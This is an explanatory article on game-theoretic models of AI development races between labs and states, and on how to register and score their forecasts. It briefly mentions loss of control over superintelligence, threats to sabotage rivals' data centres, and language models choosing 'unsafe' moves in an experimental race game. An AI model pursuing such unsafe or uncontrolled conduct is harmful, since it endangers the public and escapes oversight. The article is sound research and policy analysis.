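# Registering and Scoring the Forecasts of AI Race Models

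## What does it mean to register an AI race model's forecasts in advance?

An AI race model is a formal model (a game, a simulation or a system of equations) of companies or states that compete to develop artificial intelligence and have to choose between speed and safety. Economists have modelled ordinary research races since the late 1970s. The AI versions add the possibility that one competitor's haste leads to a disaster.

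A registered forecast is a probability that a defined event will happen by a set date, which the forecaster publishes with a timestamp before anyone knows the outcome. Registering a race model's forecasts means working out such probabilities from the model and publishing them, so that later events can count as evidence for or against it.

### Two developers, in numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest race models. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1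 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time, there is no disaster, and each expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 59.5%. One in ten of its wins now ends in disaster, but its expected payoff still rises to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, and each team keeps gaining from its own cuts until both are at 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither team can gain by changing its safety level alone. A further cut to 0.4, for example, would lower a team's payoff from 0.25 to about 0.24. The risk of disaster is now 50%, and each team expects half the payoff it would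 get if both took full precautions.

The formula for this case is s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, and s = 1 whenever µ is at least en. Increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If each team learns its own capability, the risk for two teams at e = 1 rises to 67%, which also surprised Armstrong and colleagues.

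Models that share a core mechanism like this one but differ in parameters and details form a model family. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) belongs to a different family. In its model, two firms adjust their speed continuously, and the danger grows with the distance between the leader's capability and a safety threshold that advances at its own pace.

### Why there is nothing to check the models against

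No AI race has ended, so nobody can test a race model by comparing its predicted finish with a real one. There is only a partial record of what developers and states have done so far, which includes releases, delays, public commitments and changes to safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. For biological risk, OpenAI has moved up to the level its framework calls High, and Anthropic has moved up to the level its framework calls ASL-3. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the forecasting group AI Futures Project of its own scenario, includes both moves.

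A modeller who already knows this record can usually make a model agree with it. In the two-team example, raising enmity, e, from 0.5 to 1 lowers the equilibrium safety level from 1 to 0.5. Nobody can measure enmity directly, so the modeller could fit almost any safety level in that range by choosing e.

The problem is subtler in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They open their paper with a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, for companies to pace the frontier, and ask when firms would do so out of self-interest. Racing is the only equilibrium if the hazard is low, pacing is the only one if it is high, and both are equilibria in between. If the true hazard is in the middle range, the model is compatible with firms either pacing or racing next year. Events can then test the model only if someone assigns probabilities to the two outcomes beforehand.

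Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe the wider field similarly, saying it lacks resolved forecasts (forecasts whose outcome someone has decided under written rules) and independent validation of its influential models. They recommend systematically comparing model predictions with outcomes. Language models drafted most of the report and human researchers checked it, and it covers models of when advanced AI will arrive rather than race models. Its criticisms probably apply more strongly to race models, since arrival models at least produce dates.

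### Does it matter which came first, the theory or the fact?

Philosophers of science have argued about prediction for nearly two centuries. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, says a hypothesis accommodates data if it fits them because its author designed it to, and predicts data if it fits them without that design. On this definition, a hypothesis can predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about the odd motion of Mercury's orbit well before Einstein, yet many philosophers count it as a prediction of general relativity because he seemingly did not use it to build the theory. Future events are the easy case, because the modeller cannot have used them and an outsider can verify this without guessing what the modeller had in mind.

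Philosophers disagree about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for accommodating one already known. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and should not sway scientists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the later debate, in which Popper broadly sided with prediction and John Maynard Keynes called its special virtue imaginary. Keynes held that a person who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some independent reason for it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, supports the hypothesis. On his account, only a hypothesis's prior support and its fit with the evidence matter, so a mere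 guess gains nothing from being made early.

Colin Howson later gave this view a probabilistic form. Suppose two race models start out equally probable, at 50% each. One implies that a certain developer will shorten its safety testing this year. The other has an adjustable parameter with ten equally likely settings, of which one implies the shortening and the other nine exclude it. The developer shortens its testing, and the second modeller sets the parameter to match. That tuned version had only a 5% probability to begin with, so the first model is now ten times as probable. The result doesn't depend on whether either modeller made the forecast before the event.

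On the other side, Maher (1988) argued in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* that evidence confirms a theory less strongly if people already knew it when they proposed the theory. In his best-known example, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person predicts all hundred in advance and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone trusts the second person more about the hundredth toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so that person very likely has a reliable method. Marc Lange then changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate, starting with tails. The difference between the two people almost disappears, because the first can see the pattern as well as the second can.

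Lange's variant suggests that what matters is something that usually accompanies prediction. Philosophers call this position weak predictivism, and most of the recent literature takes it. Even several critics of prediction's special status concede some form of it.

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) gives the version of the argument that bears most directly on race models. Real data contain noise, and a theory that fits the data too closely has copied some of that noise, so it will do worse on new data. Statisticians call this overfitting, and models with many adjustable parameters are the most prone to it. One standard correction, the Akaike information criterion, takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. A model with two parameters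 and a log probability of −14 scores −16, while a model with six parameters and a log probability of −11 scores −17, so the simpler model ranks higher despite its worse fit.

Hitchcock and Sober give an example with two scientists. Penny builds a theory on the first part of a data set and predicts the rest accurately. Annie builds hers after seeing all the data. If both end up with the same theory, or if an outsider can compare the two theories' Akaike scores, it makes no difference that only Penny made predictions. But if the outsider cannot see the theories or how they were built, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and Annie has no comparable evidence. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often science resembles each case.

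Race models look much more like the case where the outsider doesn't know how the model was built. A published paper lists its parameters, but usually not the payoff functions its author tried and dropped, or the decisions about who counts as a player and which real events count as "unsafe". These choices can work like adjustable parameters, and no one can put a number on k. Registration is still needed on the Keynesian view, because Howson's calculation works only if someone has honestly spread the probability over the parameter's possible values, and a modeller who has seen the outcome is badly placed to do that. Registration records the spread before the outcome is known.

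However, Dellsén argues that someone who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to bend the data towards it, while someone who fits a theory to existing data can just bend the theory. A race modeller can hardly fabricate the conduct of a large company, but could still interpret that conduct too generously, so the procedure needs written rules and a judge other than the modeller.

### The procedure in five steps

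1. Derive the probabilities. The 0.5 in the example above is a safety level. It is not the chance that a particular company will do a particular thing by next June. To get from one to the other, the modeller needs auxiliary assumptions, which lie outside the model and link its variables to observable events. These belong in the registration as well.

2. Fix the wording. Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether the forecast event happened. Rogers (2022), in *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power*, gives a made-up example from climate science. Two groups dispute whose model better anticipates large storms, and the question "whose estimate will be more accurate?" gets them nowhere. They settle on whether Kansas will have 300 or more tornadoes in 2024, a number that one simulation allows and the other excludes. Even then they may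 still have to agree on how to measure and which published source to trust. For a race model, "will developer X cut corners?" would need the same treatment.

3. Publish with a timestamp. Lying about whether one predicted a result or only accommodated it is, in a comparison that *State of the field* takes from the philosopher Gardner, akin to fabricating data. A timestamp that the modeller cannot alter removes the suspicion. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, starts from the complaint that most evaluations rely on a central authority to record predictions honestly and to prevent later changes, and it uses a public blockchain instead. A simpler option is a forecasting platform, a website such as Metaculus or Good Judgment Open that collects probabilities on dated questions, decides the outcomes and keeps the scores. Participants have to trust the platform as referee.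 Rogers thinks this is usually fine for questions like whether one country will invade another, and much less so in technical fields where the only competent judges are the forecasters' competitors.

4. Wait. The modeller is free to improve the model in the meantime, but the improved version needs its own forecasts with its own timestamp. The old ones stand.

5. Score. When the date passes, the judge applies the resolution criteria and each registered forecast becomes a resolved one. A proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters on average for stating the probability they actually believe, then turns the forecasts into numbers that people can compare across rival models.

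Narrative scenarios are graded more loosely. The AI Futures Project describes its method for *AI 2027*, its detailed story about the next few years of AI, as roughly to write a concrete trajectory, wait, see whether things are on track, and adjust the speed of the story. The group made many of its predictions concrete and published them in advance. But it measures the pace of progress relative to the story instead of scoring stated probabilities, and its members do the grading themselves. *AI 2027* predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as the chatbot scandals of 2023–2024, except where users provoked them. The "MechaHitler" episode with xAI's chatbot Grok that year was partly provoked by users and partly not, and without resolution criteria, the graders could only call it unclear how far it should count.

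A pundit's annual list of predictions can have dates, and sometimes probabilities and clear wording, but the predictions aren't derived from a model. If the pundit does well, readers learn something about the pundit's judgement but get no evidence for or against any particular explanation of why developers race.

### Has anyone done it?

As of early October 2026, no published race model is known to have gone through all five steps, though an obscure or unpublished attempt may exist. Most of the models don't complete step one. Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which asks when two rival states would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence, is also a one-shot game and leaves a version with successive moves for future work. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* does include time, and bounds the probability of disaster by each date, but it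 measures time in its own units, defined so that the top development speed is one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play a repeated race game, choosing in each round between slower safe development and faster unsafe development. Rounds are closer to calendar time, but nobody has said how many months a round lasts, and the paper warns that the game does not fully model a real AI company.

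## What do rival families of race models say developers and states will do?

Published race models fall roughly into four families: contests in which competitors trade safety for speed, evolutionary models and the experiments based on them, pacing games that unfold over time, and models of rival states. Their forecasts are more alike than one might expect on who cuts corners, but differ on whether openness helps. In a competing account, there is no race, and developers and states respond to regulation, revenue and domestic politics and pay little attention to each other's position.

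### Contests between safety and speed

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, how much safety a team gives up depends on what it knows. If every team can see every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level is Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e), where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is enmity, as before. At that level, it is not worthwhile for the runner-up to cut its own precautions to overtake. Close races are therefore more dangerous. With e = 1, for example, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

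With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. In the earlier example, where nobody knew any team's capability, it was 50% and 80%. The model's best-known results are that more competitors and more information both increase the risk.

Both results can reverse, depending on e and µ. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters far more than precautions, extra teams make the race safer. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only a weak team has reason to take risks and the winner among five teams is rarely weak. Publishing capabilities can also be safer than keeping them private. At e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, two teams face a risk of 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. The risk is 50% when teams don't know even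 their own capabilities, which is always the safest case.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to this model an agreement in which firms promise in advance to donate a share of any extremely large profits from AI. The promise narrows the gap between winning and losing, so it works like a reduction in enmity. If firms pledge half the prize and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. With two teams and public capabilities, the risk then drops from 67% to about 49%. The paper also finds that firms have more reason to join when the competition is more dangerous, which could be tested.

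*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models how long the race takes. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. With three labs, each takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. In the baseline, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule on research shares lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 4%.

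The 18 months and the 75% are not findings, however. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to put half their computing power into research. What the model adds is how labs respond to a change:

- If one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way.
- An agreement that audits safety without limiting speed does not slow the race. Gan applies this to the White House Accord of September 2026.
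- If every lab published its research findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace.

Gan's result on publishing looks like the reverse of Armstrong and colleagues' result on information, but the labs in Gan's model share the capability itself, while those in the older model only learn how capable the others are.

In Gan's model, adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger stays the same. If each new lab brings its own danger, labs may put a smaller share into research as others join, although total risk still rises in the calibrated cases. Observers can measure speed far more easily than risk, but slower research after a new lab enters would not refute the model.

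### Evolutionary models, and people who play them

In evolutionary models, players follow simple strategies, tend to copy whoever earns more, and occasionally switch strategies at random. The modeller looks at which strategies become common in the population, without assuming that competitors work out an equilibrium.

In *To regulate or not* (2019), which contains Han and colleagues' baseline model, a developer needs a certain number of development rounds to win and plays safe or unsafe in each. Safe play costs more and is slower. Unsafe play risks a setback that affects only that player, and the risk grows in proportion to how often the player skips precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) keeps the rounds but makes the chance of disaster depend on how often the winning team skipped precautions. According to Bova and colleagues, early results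 from this work show that, without policy incentives, firms often ignore safety norms in the hope of beating their rivals.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a game of this kind in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. Unsafe play also earned more in each round, 2.4 against 1.0 if the rival played safe and 2.0 against 0.6 if the rival played unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. A player who won or tied then risked losing everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

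Unsafe play is tempting even in the 90% version. If two players always play safe for nine rounds, the average length, they earn 59 each. If one plays unsafe once, that player wins outright but has a 10% chance of losing everything, for an expected payoff of about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two hypotheses. They expected people to play safer when the maximum risk was higher, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither. Participants played unsafe about as often in the 60% version as in the 90% version.

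The finding in the paper's title comes from later exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The most robust pattern is that the odds of a participant playing unsafe were roughly 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Being behind was also associated with more unsafe play, but this evidence is weaker. In the full regression, the effect of position is statistically significant only if the analysis includes the participant's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). The effect also seems to depend on the participant's own last move. A lead made unsafe play less likely after a safe move, but after an unsafe move the estimated coefficients add up to a small effect in the opposite direction.

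The experiment shows which features of a race are associated with unsafe choices among competitors. It cannot show that racing made anyone less safe, because it had no group that developed without a competitor.

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. One always plays safe and one always plays unsafe. The other two copy the rival's previous move, one after opening safe and the other after opening unsafe. When players strongly favour whatever earns more, the most common strategy is to always play unsafe in the 10% version, to open unsafe and then copy in the 60% version, and to open safe and then copy in the 90% version. The model reproduces the broad pattern across the three versions, but it accommodates the results, in Dellsén's terms, because Fernández Domingos and Han chose its strategies after seeing the data. It also fits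 best with a good deal of random behaviour.

*Humans Are More Diverse* replicates the experiment with language models in place of the participants, in races of two to five players. The researchers first checked whether the models could follow the game by asking 41 short questions about the rules, payoffs and state of the race. Some models recalled the rules well but lost track of who was ahead or miscalculated their expected payoff. Changing the required answer format, but not the rules, could change a model's later moves.

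The seven models in the study did not share a common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play reacted differently to a rival's last move and to falling behind, and unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors in races of three to five players. The researchers call these findings exploratory. At most, they mean that the human pattern does not automatically carry over to another kind of player, which is a reason for caution in applying it to companies.

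### Pacing games

In the models so far, competitors either choose once or pick between two options in each round. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's game choose only their speed, which they adjust continuously. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β. The safety threshold represents the state of safety research and how ready institutions are, and it moves at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. A disaster would end both firms' profits.

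Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, with cutoffs at (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α separating its low, middle and high ranges. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research, represented by a higher g, makes restraint easier to sustain by lowering the cutoffs. At g = 0.9, they are 0.1 and 0.2.

In the pacing equilibrium, two firms that are level with each other race until they reach the threshold and advance in step with it after that. If they are somewhat above it, both pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, both race, because pausing would sacrifice too much growth and leave them waiting too long with systems that remain dangerous. This may be the model's least comfortable implication, since outsiders will most want a pause when capability is far ahead of safety.

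When the firms are not level, the follower always races until it catches up. The leader can let it catch up by pausing, either at once or after racing a little further, or it can never pause. Its choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader whose rival will race forever gets a payoff of 0.340 if it slows down for a while and 0.345 if it races immediately, so it races.

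Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms see each other's progress only after a lag, because a new model stays internal until its developer deploys it. A firm can speed up unnoticed during the lag. If the threshold moves at half of top speed, a six-month lag gives the cheating firm a lead of three months of top-speed development, which its rival can never close. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. Outside evaluators who report on internal models would shorten the lag.

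But with any lag, joint racing is also an equilibrium, no matter how high the danger is. So observing two firms race can't count decisively against this version of the model. A lasting joint pause could, but only if people agreed that the danger was low.

### Rival states

Models of states add the risk that the winner will dominate the loser and the option of attacking a competitor. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the premises of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. Those premises are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that the same premises make a race extremely dangerous even for the winner. It could provoke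 a war or end in loss of control over the AI, and success would concentrate enormous power in a few hands at home.

They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (This reads their printed table with the second player's payoff first, the only reading that fits their definition.) Each state wants to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is better whatever the other state does.

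How much trust a state needs depends on the payoffs. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the state thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman are right that their argument would still work if states only mildly preferred mutual restraint, but if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back.

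They also describe how mistrust leads to a race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. It will then go ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma, which they regard as central to the case for racing. One of their objections is that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

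A state that has fallen behind can also attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the project is finished, or steal its research. Katzke and Futerman count this among the dangers of racing, and cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. Others see the same threat as a safeguard. Fudenberg and Koh mention two proposals, one by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang and one by the AI Futures Project, that outline how the threat of sabotaging a rival's data centres could keep the United States and China cooperating. If the threat works, nobody attacks, and an outside observer cannot tell whether the restraint comes from the threat or from trust.

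*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* reduces the choice to pausing or racing, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. What states do then depends on the gap in capability between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the uncertainty over whether superintelligence is possible, and above all C, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the value of a safe win. There are four possible situations:

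- If C is high enough, both states pause.
- If the fear of being beaten outweighs C, both race. This is most likely when the states are nearly level.
- In between, both pausing and both racing are stable, and the outcome depends on trust.
- The leader may pause while the laggard, which sees a small chance to overtake, races.

None of the four has a leader that races while the laggard pauses, so that is the one pattern that would count against the model. The paper also cites open letters, expert statements and a 2023 YouGov poll as evidence that people now perceive C as higher than before. In the poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, but public polls are weak evidence of how governments weigh the risk.

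In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, no catastrophe is large enough to stop the race. The disaster would hit every player, but the winner gains a sizeable advantage, so the players deploy early as if there were no risk. This model and the moratorium model probably disagree because they make different assumptions about how much a player can protect itself by holding back alone. In the moratorium model, holding back gives some protection, so a state pauses when C is high enough, even if its rival races.

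### An account without a race

All of these models assume that competitors respond mainly to each other, which may be wrong. A developer might lengthen its testing because a law takes effect, or release a model earlier because it needs the revenue. A government might loosen its rules because of an election or effective lobbying.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) come close to part of this view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They write that a narrative of a race with China has taken hold in the United States, but that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They do not offer a general theory of what drives either country, and they worry that the United States could provoke a real race. If they are right about China, the two-state models treat it as a competitor in a race it has not joined.

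The main alternative explanation of companies' behavior is that they are pursuing profit. Gan deliberately leaves customer services out of the labs' payoffs to isolate the incentive to go faster. Anyone who believes that revenue explains most releases would say that he has removed the main cause. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warning that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. On that view, a leading developer's call for a slower frontier may be commercially motivated and is no evidence that it fears a shared disaster.

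This account is looser than a formal model and can explain almost any single event after the fact. Its distinctive prediction is that the timing of a developer's moves will match laws, earnings and elections, and will not follow rivals' moves once those causes are taken into account. They have to be taken into account because two developers that delay a release in the same month may be responding to each other or waiting for the same regulator.

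### Five events and what each account implies

The table gives only directions, and turning them into probabilities takes further assumptions. An S marks a direction that researchers in that family state for the matching move in their own model or experiment. An I marks one inferred here from the logic of the model or account.

| Event | Safety–speed contests | Evolutionary models and experiments | Pacing games | Rival states | Regulation, revenue and politics |
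|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader slows down. Do its competitors slow too? | Part of the way (S) | Yes, they tend to copy (I) | Not until they catch up (S) | Yes with enough trust, but a laggard may race on (S) | No (I) |
| A competitor falls behind. Does it take fewer precautions? | Yes (S) | Yes, on exploratory evidence (S) | Yes, since it races (I) | Yes (S) | No (I) |
| Another developer reaches the frontier. Does the risk rise? | Usually (S) | No steady effect, in races between language models (S) | No direction: two firms only | No direction: two states only | Only if it takes others' customers (I) |
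| Outsiders start to report on unreleased models. Is restraint more likely? | Usually not (S) | Yes, if the reports show rivals being careful (I) | Yes (S) | Yes (S) | No (I) |
| Estimates of the danger rise sharply. Do competitors slow down? | Somewhat (I) | Hardly, if the risk was already high (S) | Yes, past a threshold (S) | Yes, past a threshold, in the moratorium model; no, in the pre-emption model (S) | Only if governments or customers react (I) |

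All four families of race models imply that a competitor takes fewer precautions when it falls behind. If developers regularly weakened their safety frameworks after falling behind, that would support racing in general over the non-race account, but it would hardly help distinguish the four families from one another.

Reports on unreleased models distinguish the families better. Pacing games and the trust dilemma both imply that such reports help, because each competitor can make its own restraint depend on what it sees the others do. In Armstrong and colleagues' contest, the teams move only once, so nobody can reward restraint or punish cheating, and a team that learns how close its rival is can only adjust its own precautions. The outcome would therefore count for or against their contest, but it would not distinguish a pacing game from a trust dilemma.

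Contest and evolutionary models again predict the same direction of change, with competitors slowing down when the leader does. The models may well differ in how much and how soon competitors slow, which a forecast of direction alone cannot capture.

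## How is a race model turned into dated probabilities?

A prediction such as "a competitor that falls behind takes fewer precautions" gives a direction but no size or date. To add them, a modeller chooses an observable event, links the model's variables to it, and puts a probability distribution on every unmeasured quantity. The modeller then runs the model many times, and the forecast is the share of runs in which the event happens by a given date. The model does not determine most of the modeller's choices, and they can affect the forecast as much as the model does.

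### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are fictitious and say nothing about any real company.

In a model where Developer A leads Developer B, the event to forecast might be that B publishes, within six months of A's next major release, a version of its safety framework that loosens an existing commitment. The modeller should fix the event before seeing what the model is good at. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) shows why with an earlier study of social media that changed little more than the question, keeping the same data and type of model. Accuracy was close to 100% when the question was whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, because few posts do and "no" is nearly always right. When the question was how many re-posts it would get, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A race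 modeller could get similarly high accuracy by asking only about events that almost never happen.

The model's one equation sets B's safety level after A's release at s = 1 − kG, with a floor of 0. G is the number of months B is behind, and k measures how strongly B reacts to being behind. All four families of race models share some version of this mechanism.

Nobody outside B can see s, so the modeller needs auxiliary assumptions to connect it to a published document. The example has three:

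- If s is below 0.75, B's practice has moved so far from its promises that it wants to loosen them.
- A company that wants to loosen its commitments has a 10% chance of publishing the looser text in any given month.
- Any other company has a 1% chance per month of doing the same, for reasons unrelated to the race.

The next step is to choose prior distributions, which give the probability of each value of an unknown quantity before the evidence comes in. Here G is 2, 4 or 6 months and k is 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15, with all values equally likely and G independent of k. A real modeller could estimate G from the dates of past releases, but would have much less evidence for k. Taking k from an experiment like Fernández Domingos and Han's would add another auxiliary assumption, that companies react as those participants did.

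In each run, the program draws a value for G and one for k. If it draws G = 4 and k = 0.10, then s is 0.6. Because this is below 0.75, the program gives B a 10% chance of publishing in each of the six months and records whether B published. It repeats this about 10,000 times and counts the runs in which B published.

This example can be checked by hand. In six of the nine combinations of G and k, s is below 0.75, and the probability of a looser text within six months is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. In the other three it is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 6%. The average over all nine is 33%, and an estimate from 10,000 simulated runs would normally be within a percentage point of that.

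Each combination gives either 47% or 6%, and the 33% forecast reflects the modeller's uncertainty about which combination applies. Lee, Criss and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust Modeling in Cognitive Science* that Bayesian models make predictions like this automatically, because they need both priors and a rule that turns parameters into outcomes.

The table shows what happens when the modeller changes one thing at a time.

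| Change to the example | Probability that B loosens a commitment |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Monthly chance of publishing halved, to 5% | 20% |
| Monthly chance of publishing doubled, to 20% | 51% |
| B's reaction k halved | 20% |
| B's reaction k doubled | 42% |
| k set to 0, so that B ignores A | 6% |

The monthly chance of publishing depends on how quickly a company's managers and lawyers rewrite documents, which has little to do with racing. Yet halving or doubling it moves the forecast between 20% and 51%, a wider range than halving or doubling k does. A modeller who wants to test the racing part of the model would do better to find an event with fewer steps between the model and the public record, or at least to estimate the publishing rate from past revisions.

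### What a failed forecast refutes

Suppose six months pass and B has not loosened anything in the document. The model may be wrong, or B may have cut its precautions without changing the document. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that scientists never test a hypothesis by itself, only together with all the assumptions they used to derive the prediction. A failed prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

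In the example, the race model and the account in which B ignores A each start at a probability of 50%. Six months without a looser text has a probability of 67% under the race model and 94% under the other account, so if that happens, the race model falls to 42%. But suppose the modeller had never published the 10% figure, and explains afterwards that companies hardly ever rewrite such documents, perhaps in 1% of months, whatever the pressure. Both accounts then give 94%, and the race model stays at 50%. *A Falsificationist Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* warns that researchers can deflect falsification in this way.

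If the 10% is on record, the drop to 42% stands. The modeller can still argue for 1%, but only as part of an amended model. The amended model's forecasts would be identical to those of the account in which B ignores A, so this kind of question could never provide evidence for it over that account.

Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers also register which assumptions are core, those that motivated the test, and which are ancillary. In the example, the core assumption is that s falls as G grows, and the values 0.75, 10% and 1% are ancillary. Crüwell and Evans (2021), in *Preregistration in diverse contexts*, explain that without this distinction a researcher can dismiss a core assumption as ancillary once it performs badly.

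As another precaution, the modeller could test the auxiliary assumptions separately, checking the 1% against companies that aren't behind anyone. The 10% is harder to check, since nobody can observe which companies want to loosen their commitments. *A Falsificationist Treatment* predicts this kind of trouble in "softer" sciences, where measurements are noisy and constructs are vague, as a company's "safety level" certainly is.

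Dethier, in *On the Role of Auxiliary Assumptions in the Production of Evidence*, thinks that Duhem's argument mistakenly conflates the assumptions a scientist needs to derive a prediction with those needed for the outcome to count as evidence. The example fits this objection rather well. The 33% forecast can't be derived without the 10% figure, but if B does loosen a commitment, that favours the race model for any monthly chance above 1%. The event is about three times as probable under the race model as under the other account if the chance is 5%, almost six times if it is 10%, and nearly nine times if it is 20%. The Duhem problem is therefore much worse for this forecast if B doesn't loosen a commitment.

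### Models without probabilities, dates or a single equilibrium

The toy model was built for the purpose. Published equilibrium models usually need more work.

Some race models give no probabilities about conduct. In Fudenberg and Koh's baseline model, the firms' speeds follow a fixed path until a disaster occurs, and only the time of the disaster is random. Lee and colleagues describe the same difficulty in psychology. Expected utility theory implies that a person facing a certain pair of gambling problems will choose the safe option in both or the risky option in both. The theory rules out mixed answers, but some people give them. Adding an assumption about errors gives mixed answers a probability. If each choice has an independent 10% chance of being a slip, 18% of people will give a mixed answer. A race modeller can likewise assume that a firm departs from its equilibrium speed in some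 share of months, and can put priors on the quantities nobody has measured.

The registration should also include the size of the errors, because a model with enough noise fits almost anything. When Fernández Domingos and Han fitted their evolutionary model to their experiment, the best match had a selection strength (how strongly players favour whatever earns more) of 0.01, compared with their reference value of 2. The rate of random strategy changes rose from 0.02 to 0.05. If settings were chosen this way after the results came in, the model would count as amended.

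Dated probabilities also require a model that runs in calendar time. Gan's model runs in months, but Fudenberg and Koh use a unit of time that isn't tied to the calendar. In two of their numerical examples, profits grow at a rate of 1 per unit while both firms race, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit. If profits in a race double every year, one unit is about 17 months, but firms then value a dollar of profit a year from now at about 12 cents. If firms discount at a more ordinary 10% a year, one unit is 30 years. No conversion makes both numbers plausible, so the modeller also has to choose new parameter values. The model requires firms to discount faster than their profits grow in a race, so as it stands it cannot describe firms whose profits double every year and that discount at 10%.

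Some models, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, have more than one equilibrium. Suppose a modeller assigns a 20% probability to low danger, where firms race, 30% to high danger, where they pace, and 50% to the middle range, where they may do either. The probability of racing is then between 20% and 70%.

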